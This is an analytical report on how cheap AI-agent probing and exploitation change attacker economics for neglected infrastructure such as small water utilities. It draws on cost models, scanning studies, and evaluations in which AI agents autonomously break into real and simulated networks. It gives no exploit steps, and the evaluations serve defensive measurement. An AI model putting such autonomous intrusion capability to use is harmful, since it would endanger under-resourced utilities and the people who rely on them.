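# Cheap automated probing by AI and the defence of neglected infrastructure

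## What is probing, and what makes infrastructure neglected?

Probing means examining a computer system from outside, over a network, to learn what it is and whether it has weaknesses. Neglected infrastructure means systems in use that nobody watches, maintains or can afford to replace, such as controllers in small water plants, routers whose makers have stopped updating them, and software with a few hundred users and no active author. Many such systems have sat on the open internet for years without a serious attack, partly because they weren't worth the skilled labour needed to examine them. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They make that labour cheaper.

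Small water utilities are the usual example. One might serve three thousand people from two wells and a tank. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, starts the pumps when the tank runs low. The operator can connect to it from home over the internet, which saves a drive on winter nights, but anyone else who finds its address can connect too. The same operator reads meters, repairs mains and sends water samples to the laboratory. The utility employs no security staff, and any spare money goes into pipes. The controller still runs its original software because updating it would mean stopping it, and the utility has no second one to run the pumps in the meantime.

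The utility is invented, but parts of the description fit many real ones. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, puts the US total at over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. An official named Dutton told the trade outlet MeriTalk that most water systems are small and rural. Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association, says few of the small ones have dedicated IT staff or a security budget. Hinchman calls the remote connection helpful for running pipes and pumps spread over a wide area, so having one isn't simply careless. But it has also connected to the internet a class of equipment that used to be separate from it.

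### The basic terms

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves or other machines. PLCs are part of operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes. In a water plant, OT reads tank levels, moves water through the pipes, adds chemicals and adjusts pressure. Billing and email run on ordinary information technology, where a failure costs money and frustrates people but does not usually affect the water.

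A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. NIST, the US standards institute, counts weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as programming errors, so an unchanged factory password would qualify. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, or the act of using it. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Makers stop issuing patches when a product reaches its end of support. An attack surface is all the points where an outsider can reach a system or organisation. For the small utility, that includes the controller, the billing site, the staff email and anything an installer connected years ago and forgot.

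A disclosed vulnerability normally gets a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of such flaws. Some are later classed as known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) because there is evidence of real attacks. CISA, the US cyber agency, has kept a KEV list since 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a separate one. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of use in an attack, and a clear remedy to enter CISA's list, according to the agency's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. A failed attack counts as evidence, even if the target was a decoy machine, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not.

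Those rules suit the list's purpose, which is to tell organisations what to fix first, but they make it a weak guide to neglected infrastructure. If nobody has reported a flaw in an obscure controller, the flaw has no CVE number and cannot appear on the list. Probing alone does not add an entry either, even if strangers examine the controller every day.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch or public notice exists. NIST's glossary entry for *zero day attack* emphasizes that the flaw was previously unknown. The distinction between zero-days and known flaws matters little for equipment past its end of support, because a flaw published nine years ago is as open to attack as an unpublished one.

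### Five tasks, and who had to do them

An intrusion generally involves five tasks: finding a system, recognising what it is, judging whether it is weak, getting in, and then profiting or doing damage. Probing covers the recognising and the judging. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, uses a list of four steps (reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery and exploitation) and asks whether an attacker could reliably automate all of them for a given vulnerability. That list ends at the break-in and treats everything learned beforehand as reconnaissance. Finding, recognising and judging are worth separating because they became cheap at different times.

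A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires US federal agencies to consider whether attackers can automate an exploit when deciding which flaws to patch first. Agencies must also consider how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), and how much control a successful attack would give the attackers.

Finding a system has needed almost no skill for over a decade. Recognising what it is takes little skill if the product is common, but a rare product needs somebody who knows it. Judging whether the system is weak can be clerical work, such as comparing a version number with the CVE catalogue, or original research if nobody has reported the flaw. To get in, an attacker with a ready-made exploit may only need to run it. Turning a new vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart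 cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Murphy and Stone add that choosing targets and moving through an unfamiliar network also called for human judgement. They infer from surveys of poor security practice that the supply of trained attackers limited the number of attacks, since vulnerable organisations far outnumbered them. This fits what is known about how many systems were exposed.

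The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household and office devices that appeared in 2016, is an important exception because it ran through the whole sequence without a person at each step. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) describes hundreds of thousands of compromised devices, each scanning the internet for others to infect. So full automation came well before modern AI wherever a huge number of near-identical devices shared the same weakness. People were still needed to deal with unusual controllers, local configurations and programs that only a few hundred organisations run, and such variety is common in neglected infrastructure.

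### Cheap scanning and costly judgement

A scan sends a short message to each of many internet addresses and notes which ones answer. This was slow before 2013. Griffioen and colleagues cite an estimate that an older program would take 62.5 days to check the whole internet for one kind of service. In 2013, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman at the University of Michigan introduced ZMap, a free scanner that could cover the entire standard address space of about four billion addresses in under 45 minutes from a single machine. By these figures, ZMap was about two thousand times faster.

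Use of such tools spread widely, and attackers and defenders have had much the same view of the internet for years. Griffioen and colleagues watched roughly 71,000 unused addresses, where nearly all arriving traffic is unsolicited, and counted 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 and 345 million in 2024. A newly connected machine now receives unsolicited traffic within seconds. Much of this traffic is benign. In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) attributed about 35% of internet-wide scanning packets in early 2024 to their own tool, ZMap, and traced most of that traffic to security companies and cloud providers. They also found over 300 research papers built on ZMap, and two botnets that had adopted it between 2021 and 2023.

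Even a company that scans the internet continuously misses a large share of the services on it. Each address has 65,536 numbered entrances, called ports, and a quick scan tries only one of them. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine of internet-connected systems that lists 794 million services and needs nine months to work through every port at every address. Its operators estimate that it finds 98% of the services on the ten busiest ports and 62% of those across all ports.

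A reply to a scan also reveals little about what sent it. *Ten Years of ZMap* says that such a scan discovers only potential services and that most of the work lies in the follow-up. The team behind Censys had expected collecting the data to be the hardest part, but found that processing and interpreting it was at least as hard. They maintain just over 10,000 fixed rules for recognising products, and are moving towards models that learn the patterns instead. They also report that the US government's official dictionary of product names misses large swaths of devices. Writing a rule is worth the effort for a product with thousands of customers, but much less so for a controller with forty owners, and identifying that controller has remained a job for a specialist.

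In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a group of US experts judged that AI reduces the cost and expertise needed for reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities, and that agents may be able to probe large attack surfaces and test rare cases that a human team would skip. Nadya Bliss, one of the co-authors, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that previously "you had to be a pretty sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack". The experts did not estimate how much the cost falls, and they warned that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring what AI can do in this field.

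AI also reduces the human effort needed to keep probing. Griffioen and colleagues followed ten large bursts of scanning that came after the disclosure of a vulnerability. Traffic rose sharply, in some cases to many times the yearly average, then returned to normal within weeks. The people directing the scans more likely moved on to something newer than stopped because of the expense, since sending packets costs almost nothing. A utility that left its controller unpatched through those weeks could escape attack by luck.

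Some flaws do hold attackers' interest. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) tracks scanning for Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging program, and records new addresses still joining the scanning in 2024 and 2025. Its growth curves are cumulative, so they are evidence that scanning persisted but little evidence of whether daily traffic rose. Log4Shell was also about as prominent as a vulnerability can be. Minor flaws in minor products did not attract such lasting attention, but an AI agent can recheck them every week for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

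### Four causes of neglect

Systems become neglected for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes nobody knows that the system exists or that outsiders can reach it. Dutton, describing efforts to warn water utilities about exposed equipment, told MeriTalk that many "just did not know that they had those devices internet-exposed". Federal agencies have this problem too. CISA's June directive obliges them to identify every publicly exposed asset they manage and to confirm their lists of internet addresses each quarter, which would hardly be necessary if they already had complete inventories.

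In other cases the owner knows about the system, but nobody makes a patch for it because the product has passed its end of support, the maker has closed, or the one volunteer who wrote the software has lost interest. CISA instructs federal agencies to remove a product on the KEV list from the network if it is at the end of its life or cannot be updated. An agency can do that with an old router, but a town must buy a new pump controller before it can remove the old one. Hinchman cites a water-industry task force which found that ageing OT is often incompatible with modern security measures and that upgrades may cost more than poorer water systems can raise.

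In a third kind of neglect, a patch exists but the equipment cannot be taken out of service to install it. Operators would have to stop the machine, install the patch, test the result and have a way to undo the update if it fails. An office can do this overnight, but a plant with one controller and customers who use water at all hours may have no suitable time. Staff can run the pumps by hand, as workers at a Pennsylvania water system did after an attack in 2023, but only if they know how and have the time. The National Academies group notes that defenders must keep operations running while they work, and gives this as one reason to expect repairs to speed up less than attacks.

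Lack of money and staff is the most familiar cause, and it makes the others worse because drawing up the inventory and planning the shutdown both take staff time. Hinchman reports that the legal requirements for clean and safe water can take priority over security for attention and funds, which is a defensible choice. CISA's regional staff told the GAO that basic measures such as changing default passwords were often missing. Murphy and Stone use the term trailing-edge organisations for those with old software, few security staff and slow patching, and most of their examples come from ordinary business. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A modest budget can help, though it cannot restore support for equipment whose maker has gone out of business. The small system in the US Environmental Protection Agency's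 *Water Sector Cybersecurity Program Case Study* (2024) could not justify a full-time security employee, so it hired an outside firm.

Easier probing raises the questions of which of these systems were safe mainly because nobody skilled took the trouble to look, and whether automation helps attackers more than the people who have to find and repair the weaknesses first. The National Academies group expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term. It thinks AI could favour defenders over a longer period if investment and coordination are sustained, but those are what the small utility has least of.

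## Why were so many weak systems left alone, and what does a lower cost change?

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why the internet was not in a much worse state. Most of its two billion users ignored most of the security advice they received. In one survey they cite, 90% of users shared a password across accounts. According to another source, 80% ran unpatched versions of Flash, then a common browser add-on. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account in a given year below 5%. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, nearly all of these people should have lost their accounts repeatedly.

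Florêncio and Herley describe a crowd of attackers facing a much larger crowd of users. Each attacker picks a method and tries it on as many people as possible, so the result depends on how all the users together fare against that method. They call this a sum-of-efforts defence. If enough people resist a method, it loses money and attackers drop it, which also protects the few who would have fallen for it. The weakest-link picture instead has one attacker who studies one victim and keeps trying until an attack works. Some people do face that, but there are far too few attackers for everyone to.

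Their best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a bank password. If 1% of customers do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%, an attacker gets into one account for every million people tried. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same account, and their average takings fall by another factor of a hundred. If that account holds $100, only someone who already knows whose it is can steal the money easily.

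Those percentages are assumptions. Florêncio and Herley did not measure what attackers spend or earn, so they have not tested their explanation, though it fits the pattern. They also wrote about consumers, who come to little harm partly because banks catch and reverse fraudulent transfers. A water utility has no equivalent protection for its pumps. But their main argument, that an attack has to be profitable on average and not just in one favourable case, applies to any attacker who wants money.

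### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* puts this as a condition. A profit-seeking attacker needs

average gain − average cost > 0.

The average gain counts every attack, including the failures. The cost covers finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Herley argues that this cost is never quite zero and that it is the main thing that limits attackers. If attacks were free, attackers would hit every target continuously, and people would receive far more spam than they do.

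How an attack's cost grows with the number of victims matters a great deal. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, Herley calls an attack scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N), so that doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost. Spam is scalable, and so are worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In a non-scalable attack, C(N) is proportional to N because each victim needs separate work, such as researching a person to write them a convincing email.

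Scalable attacks reach everybody, so no one can safely ignore them. An attack on millions of people is also conspicuous, so defenders notice it and rival attackers copy it. Herley thinks that only a minority of attack types scale in this way, because any step that needs individual attention makes the work grow with the number of targets.

Attacks on neglected infrastructure were mostly non-scalable. Working out what an unfamiliar controller does takes about as much work the hundredth time as the first if each controller is different. Florêncio and Herley concluded from their model that diversity protects people more than strength does, and that all users can be sloppy so long as they are sloppy in different ways. Small utilities fit this description fairly well, since each has its own installer, mix of old equipment and forgotten connections.

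Examining two thousand unlike systems with an AI agent takes roughly twice as much computing as examining one thousand, so the cost still grows in proportion to the number of targets, but the cost per target is much lower. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that this is enough to bring previously ignored systems within reach, because an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can fail most of the time and still make a profit. The next section covers measurements of how small the cost has actually become.

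### Picking out the few who would pay

Failure rates matter because attackers can't see in advance who is worth attacking. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a sorting problem. Let d be the share of a population that would yield a profit, G the net gain from each of those, and C the cost of attacking one that yields nothing. Attacking everybody makes money if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

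d > C / (G + C).

If one target in a hundred is profitable, an attacker makes a profit overall only when the net gain from that target exceeds 99 times the cost of an attempt. In a hypothetical case where a successful attack brings in $6,000 before costs and each attempt costs $1,000, more than one attempt in six has to succeed. Cutting the cost to $10 lowers that threshold to one in 600.

Below that threshold the attacker has to choose targets, which is hard to do well. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, Herley calculates that the attacker must find outward signs about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram, after decades of research and millions of cases, is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't. An attacker with an imperfect sorting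 method does best by attacking only the targets that look almost certain to be profitable, which leaves most profitable targets alone. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 100,000 is profitable, the attacker needs one success in ten attempts, and fewer than 1% of the profitable targets are attacked.

Rare victims are also harder to identify, because attackers learn which signs to look for by studying past victims and have few to study. The scammers of the title avoid having to identify victims in advance, and it takes them little effort. They tell a story so absurd that everyone except the most gullible drops out at once.

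An attacker can't find vulnerable pump controllers by waiting for replies, as an email scammer finds victims, and has to probe systems instead. Cheaper probing lowers the cost of each attempt and lets the attacker examine each candidate more closely before the expensive work begins. In Herley's formula, the threshold approaches zero as C does, and an attacker may as well go after everyone, as spammers already do.

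### Organisations that relied on a low profile

Murphy and Stone apply similar reasoning to organisations. The UK government survey they cite for the low rate of prompt patching also found that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Only 19% had given any staff security training in the previous year. Murphy and Stone infer that managers either don't expect an attack or don't expect it to cost much. They consider these expectations broadly reasonable before capable AI, though they add in a footnote that a single breach can be devastating and that much of the damage falls on customers instead of the firm.

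Besides low returns, they give two reasons why attackers left so many of these firms alone. One is that people with the right skills could earn a comfortable living in legitimate software jobs, at least in countries with a large technology industry. The other is fear of arrest. Investigators have often identified attackers from traces they left, such as reused malicious code and the hours they worked. Extradition treaties then make travel risky. Governments that tolerate hackers at home have also pressured them in order to avoid diplomatic trouble.

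Unlike Murphy and Stone, Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible for internet criminals. They see cost as the main constraint. The two pairs may be writing about different crimes. Small frauds against millions of consumers rarely justify an international investigation, while Murphy and Stone have in mind attacks that did particular damage. Cutting off a town's water would surely be in the second group.

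Attackers may also deliberately avoid important targets so as not to provoke a state. In the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, attackers locked up the company's files and demanded payment for their return. The alleged attackers later said that they had not meant to cause widespread shortages. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint will protect anyone for long. It gets harder to sustain as the number of attackers grows, and the pipeline case is evidence that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do.

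Recent UK figures partly test the claim that attacks harm few organisations. *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the national Report Fraud service recorded 323 victims in a year, in a country with millions of businesses. But *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware* (Computer Weekly, 2026) warns that few victims are willing to come forward, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. More than half of the recorded victims were small or medium-sized firms. Small size has evidently given little protection where a standard method works on firms of any size. It is more likely that other firms were spared because attacking them needed individual attention.

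### Why little-used software escaped

So far the cost in question has been the cost of each target. Software has another, which an attacker pays once per product: somebody has to find a vulnerability in it and build a working exploit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, capture this in what they call a toy model:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit.

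An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, since popular products get more protection. But it isn't a thousand times cheaper, and it reaches a thousand times fewer possible victims. In an invented example, each user is worth $1 to the attacker, and an exploit costs $500,000 for the popular program and $20,000 for the obscure one. Attacking the popular program makes a profit of $9.5 million, while attacking the obscure one loses $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of the obscure program's exploit to $2,000, attacking it makes a profit of $8,000.

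A gain of $8,000 is small, but there are a great many obscure programs. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers could move from seeking one difficult flaw in a product with millions of users to seeking thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users each.

They also argue that the unreliability of AI matters little here. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. Strictly, that 10% comes off income, not profit. In the example above, income would fall from $10,000 to $9,000, and profit would fall by an eighth, from $8,000 to $7,000. The attacks would still be profitable, whereas a software company that shipped a patch with the same failure rate would be in serious trouble.

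A rare pump controller is protected in two ways. The research needed to attack it is useful at only a handful of installations, and each installation is different enough to need some work of its own. AI reduces the effort needed for both, but may not reduce it equally, since the research is mostly reading and testing code, while each site may involve undocumented local wiring and habits.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

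The effect of a lower cost depends on how many targets are just short of being profitable to attack. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that 1,000,000 / x targets have an expected gain above x dollars. A thousand targets are then worth more than $1,000 each to an attacker, and only one is worth more than $1 million. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) gives some support for the general shape, with a few valuable targets and a long tail of poor ones. It observes that wealth and fame are very concentrated, so that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, and argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim have to ignore nearly everybody else.

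Every target has a break-even cost, equal to the gain an attacker expects from it, and an attack is profitable only if it costs less than that. Suppose examining and breaking into a system costs $1,000, and 1,000 targets are worth attacking at that cost. If AI cuts the cost to $10 and 100,000 targets become worth attacking, the number of exposed systems has risen a hundredfold, in proportion to the fall in cost.

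Now add $200 per target for getting paid and avoiding arrest, and assume that AI does nothing to reduce it. (The $200 is an average over all targets attacked, including those that yield nothing.)

| Cost that AI reduces | Cost that AI does not reduce | Total cost per target | Targets worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10 | none | $10 | 100,000 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | about 833 |
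| $10 | $200 | $210 | about 4,760 |
| nothing | $200 | $200 | 5,000 |

The same hundredfold fall in the cost of breaking in now multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by less than six, and making the break-in free would add only about 240 more. Once AI has made breaking in cheap, the remaining $200 cost limits the number of worthwhile targets. Cutting that cost to $100 would nearly double the count, to about 9,090, which is far more than any further progress in hacking could add. A different distribution would give different counts, but a target worth less than $200 would still be unprofitable as long as that cost remained.

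Much therefore depends on what makes up the $200 in practice. The obvious part is turning access into money. Herley describes how thieves with plenty of bank passwords still had to recruit people to receive the stolen money and send it on before the bank reversed the transfer. Each recruit could handle only one or two transactions, and the supply of recruits limited how much the thieves could steal. Criminals could buy access to a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries for $100 to $180, or less than 20 cents each, which suggests that a typical break-in was worth little by itself.

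Ransomware has since eased this problem. Herley mentioned it only as a possible strategy that worked best on people without backups. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues were describing a well-developed market in ransomware tools, which work on any system that stores data its owner wants back. The cost of getting paid has already fallen a long way once, for reasons that had little to do with AI, so it would be a mistake to treat the $200 as fixed.

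Evidence from criminals' own conversations suggests that getting paid is still hard. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They concluded that administration, customer management and cashing out had held most of these people back, rather than writing code, because they already had ready-made scripts. Since January 2026, when AI coding assistants came into wide use on the forums, members have often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

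The forum evidence is incomplete, since Hughes and colleagues left out serious organised crime and state hackers, and anyone with a working scheme has good reason to keep quiet about it. Their finding also seems to conflict with Murphy and Stone's view that skilled labour is the bottleneck, but both can be right because the need for skill depends on the target. Attackers can use ready-made scripts against common products, so a shortage of skill doesn't hold them back there. Nobody has written a script for a type of controller with only forty owners, so attacking one takes skill or an AI agent that can stand in for it.

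AI may also reduce the costs that the example holds fixed. Murphy and Stone point out that an agent can write fresh code for each attack and work at any hour, which removes some of the traces that lead investigators to a person. They expect defenders to develop new methods of identification eventually, but think attackers will benefit first. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to raise the attacker's gain per victim. Ransomware attackers have treated all victims alike because tailoring the demand took too much human work. A model that can read a victim's files could find out what that victim would pay most to protect.

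Competition works in the opposite direction. The example keeps the gains fixed while costs fall, but a method that gets cheaper for one attacker gets cheaper for the rest. When several attackers succeed against the same victim, Florêncio and Herley assume that they split the gain. The easiest victims are also the most likely to have been attacked already. Hughes and colleagues see something similar on the forums, where AI assistance has become standard rather than a source of extra profit, and prices for software services have dropped. Crowding would reduce the number of targets worth attacking, but it would not help victims whom others had already attacked.

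Finally, the table counts every target that would be profitable to attack, which is more than attackers have time for. Suppose the trained attackers in the example had time for only 600 attacks in total. They would choose the 600 richest targets and leave hundreds of other profitable ones alone. Murphy and Stone describe this labour shortage, which limits attacks separately from break-even cost. An attacker can rent more computing much faster than train more hackers, so AI agents directly ease the shortage.

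Attackers might not spend the extra capacity on the poorest targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates two effects. "Volume uplift" is the growth in the total number of attacks, calculated as attempts per attacker times the number of attackers, relative to the level before AI. If each attacker made three times as many attempts and there were twice as many attackers, volume uplift would be sixfold. "Target uplift" is the ability of attackers who used to choose small victims to attack larger, better-defended ones. An attacker with a capable agent and limited time might well try larger targets before smaller ones. The many small, weak systems become exposed when agents are cheap enough that an attacker can run one against a small utility without giving up a richer target.

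### Attackers who do not want money

All of this concerns people who attack for profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as the patient, well-funded intruders usually associated with states. Carlini and colleagues also set states aside, because they doubted that the AI models of the time would add much to what states could already do. These exclusions are sensible in studies of fraud and ransomware, but they matter more for water systems and other infrastructure, which a hostile government may want to disrupt for reasons other than profit.

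The break-even cost doesn't apply to a state with a fixed budget, because the state isn't earning income from its attacks. The cost per target instead determines how many targets the budget covers. With $1 million, a state could afford 1,000 targets at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10 each, and none would need to have any monetary value. The state would still have to rank them somehow. One small water plant is probably of little military interest, but the ability to interfere with several hundred at once might be of considerable interest, and a shortage of skilled staff used to limit plans on that scale.

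*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical work on attacks against the financial system, describes a state preparing for disruption as "nearly cost-insensitive". That seems right for a single important target but less so for thousands of minor ones, where even small costs add up. The paper also points out that recorded cyber incidents are largely crimes, so they reflect what criminals found worthwhile. They reveal little about what an attacker with other aims would do, and a longer record of the same kind would not help. If a utility has gone twenty years without an attack, that is mainly evidence that it is a poor target for thieves.

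Other attackers want only to get in. Carlini and colleagues describe hackers who altered the US Department of Justice's website in 1996 to read "Department of Injustice". As Herley notes, such people have succeeded as soon as they have access, and a few screenshots may be all the reward they want. They don't have to collect a ransom or move stolen money, so most of the $200 in the worked example doesn't apply to them, though they still fear arrest. A fall in the cost of breaking in therefore affects vandals and activists more than thieves. Vandals and activists stayed away from unusual equipment mainly because they lacked the skill to attack it.

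Being overlooked protects a system even less when someone has a reason to attack the organisation that runs it. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for web applications. Its staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state actors got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone remark that if the attackers had been less motivated, the forgotten application might have stayed in place until someone replaced it during routine maintenance.

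### WannaCry and the attacks that hit everyone

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers around the world in 2017, is an awkward case for any theory that systems stay safe because attackers choose other targets. Nobody chose the victims individually, so a low profile gave no protection. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, but its purpose is still unclear, according to Murphy and Stone.

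In one respect, the attack fits Herley's distinction, because worms are scalable and the attacker has no reason to leave anyone out. The attackers had also avoided most of the development cost in Carlini and colleagues' formula, because the US National Security Agency had known of the underlying exploit for years and another group had leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the attack, so the victims were mainly organisations and people who had not yet installed it and had, until then, got away with patching slowly.

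The attack failed as a business. The attackers received only about $250,000 in ransom, or roughly a dollar per infected computer. Herley meant the profit condition to explain which attacks continue year after year, so a single loss-making attack doesn't refute it. But this case limits what one can conclude from the condition, because an attack that makes no commercial sense and is never repeated in the same form can still do more damage than years of profitable crime.

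Widespread neglect doesn't reliably end in such a disaster, either. Florêncio and Herley cite an earlier worm, Slapper, which had great potential for harm but never fulfilled it, even though fewer than 40% of system administrators had installed a long-available patch. The economic theory explains why most per-target attacks on weak systems don't happen. It is much less useful for predicting which shared flaw will lead to the next WannaCry, because that depends on who obtains an exploit and what they want to do with it.

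WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, or about $16,000 for every dollar of ransom. Florêncio and Herley had considered attackers who gain far less than their victims lose, suggested vandalism as a possible example, and left such cases out of their analysis. The omission matters little for consumer fraud, where a thief who empties an account gains at most what the owner loses, but it is a serious gap for infrastructure. In the version of the worked example without the extra $200, half of the 100,000 targets that become worth attacking at $10 would bring the attacker less than $20 each, but an owner could lose far more, for example if the target is the only pump controller in a small town.

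## How far has the cost of probing fallen?

The worked example assumed that AI had cut the cost of examining and breaking into a system from $1,000 to $10. No published measurement seems to cover a small water utility, but researchers have measured the cost of using AI agents on a university network, simulated companies and short technical exercises. The cost of tasks that models could already do has fallen very fast. In one comparison, it fell by a factor of about 45 between models released five months apart. Taking over a whole company network without human help still costs hundreds of dollars, which is a lot to spend on one obscure target.

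### Agents against paid testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Testing firms typically charge $100 to $300 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). In the paper's experiment, an agent built on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, took over user accounts on an office network for an average of $17.47 per account. The agent started inside the network, so this figure doesn't include the cost of getting in.

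*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Each person received $2,000 and had up to ten hours. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions. One used a mixture of models from several companies, cost $59 an hour and outscored nine of the ten people. The other used only OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and outscored five. The paper's summary gives the rank of the first version beside the price of the second, so the two are easy to confuse. The average US tester earns about $60 an hour, so the higher-scoring version was barely cheaper than a person.

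Dividing the cost of ten hours by the number of valid findings gives a rough cost per finding. The figures for people use the $60 wage instead of the flat fee.

| Tester | Findings reported | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked person | 13 | 13 | about $46 |
| Average of the ten people | 7.1 | 6.9 | about $87 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | about $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | about $30 |

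These prices are not adjusted for the severity of each flaw, so they make the cheap version look like better value than it was. Its total score, which rewarded severity and difficulty, was less than half that of the top-ranked person. But the human figures are based on a tester's wage, and using the rates a firm charges its clients would raise them by at least two thirds. In 2025, then, an agent was somewhat cheaper than a person, but nowhere near a hundred times cheaper.

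The agents chose their own steps, but a researcher watched them throughout and could stop them. The university's IT staff, who monitored the network, knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked.

Both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness in an older server that all ten people missed, a result directly relevant to neglected equipment. Six of the people found the same weakness in a server with a modern web interface, but their browsers would not open the older server's page and they gave up. The agent did worse when it had to use a graphical interface, and missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten people found.

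The full 16-hour run of the agent's cheaper version cost less than four cents a machine when divided across 8,000 machines. No other measurement comes closer to a price for probing, but the agent can't have examined most of those machines closely. By the same calculation, ten hours of a person's wages come to less than eight cents a machine.

### Simulated company networks

Models have improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines and weak defences. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps, or $1,200 of labour at $60 an hour. The AI agent starts with access to the network and works alone.

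Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on this range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Neither open-weight model completed the attack. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

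In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had finished it once in ten attempts in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5.

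AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agents received an objective and no further help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the objective in all 12 runs. The median time was 15.4 hours, so the five hours in the title presumably refer to a fast run.

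*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor both succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while its successor's median cost was $168. The cost of this attack therefore fell by about 60% from one version to the next. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model in the test that could complete the attack.

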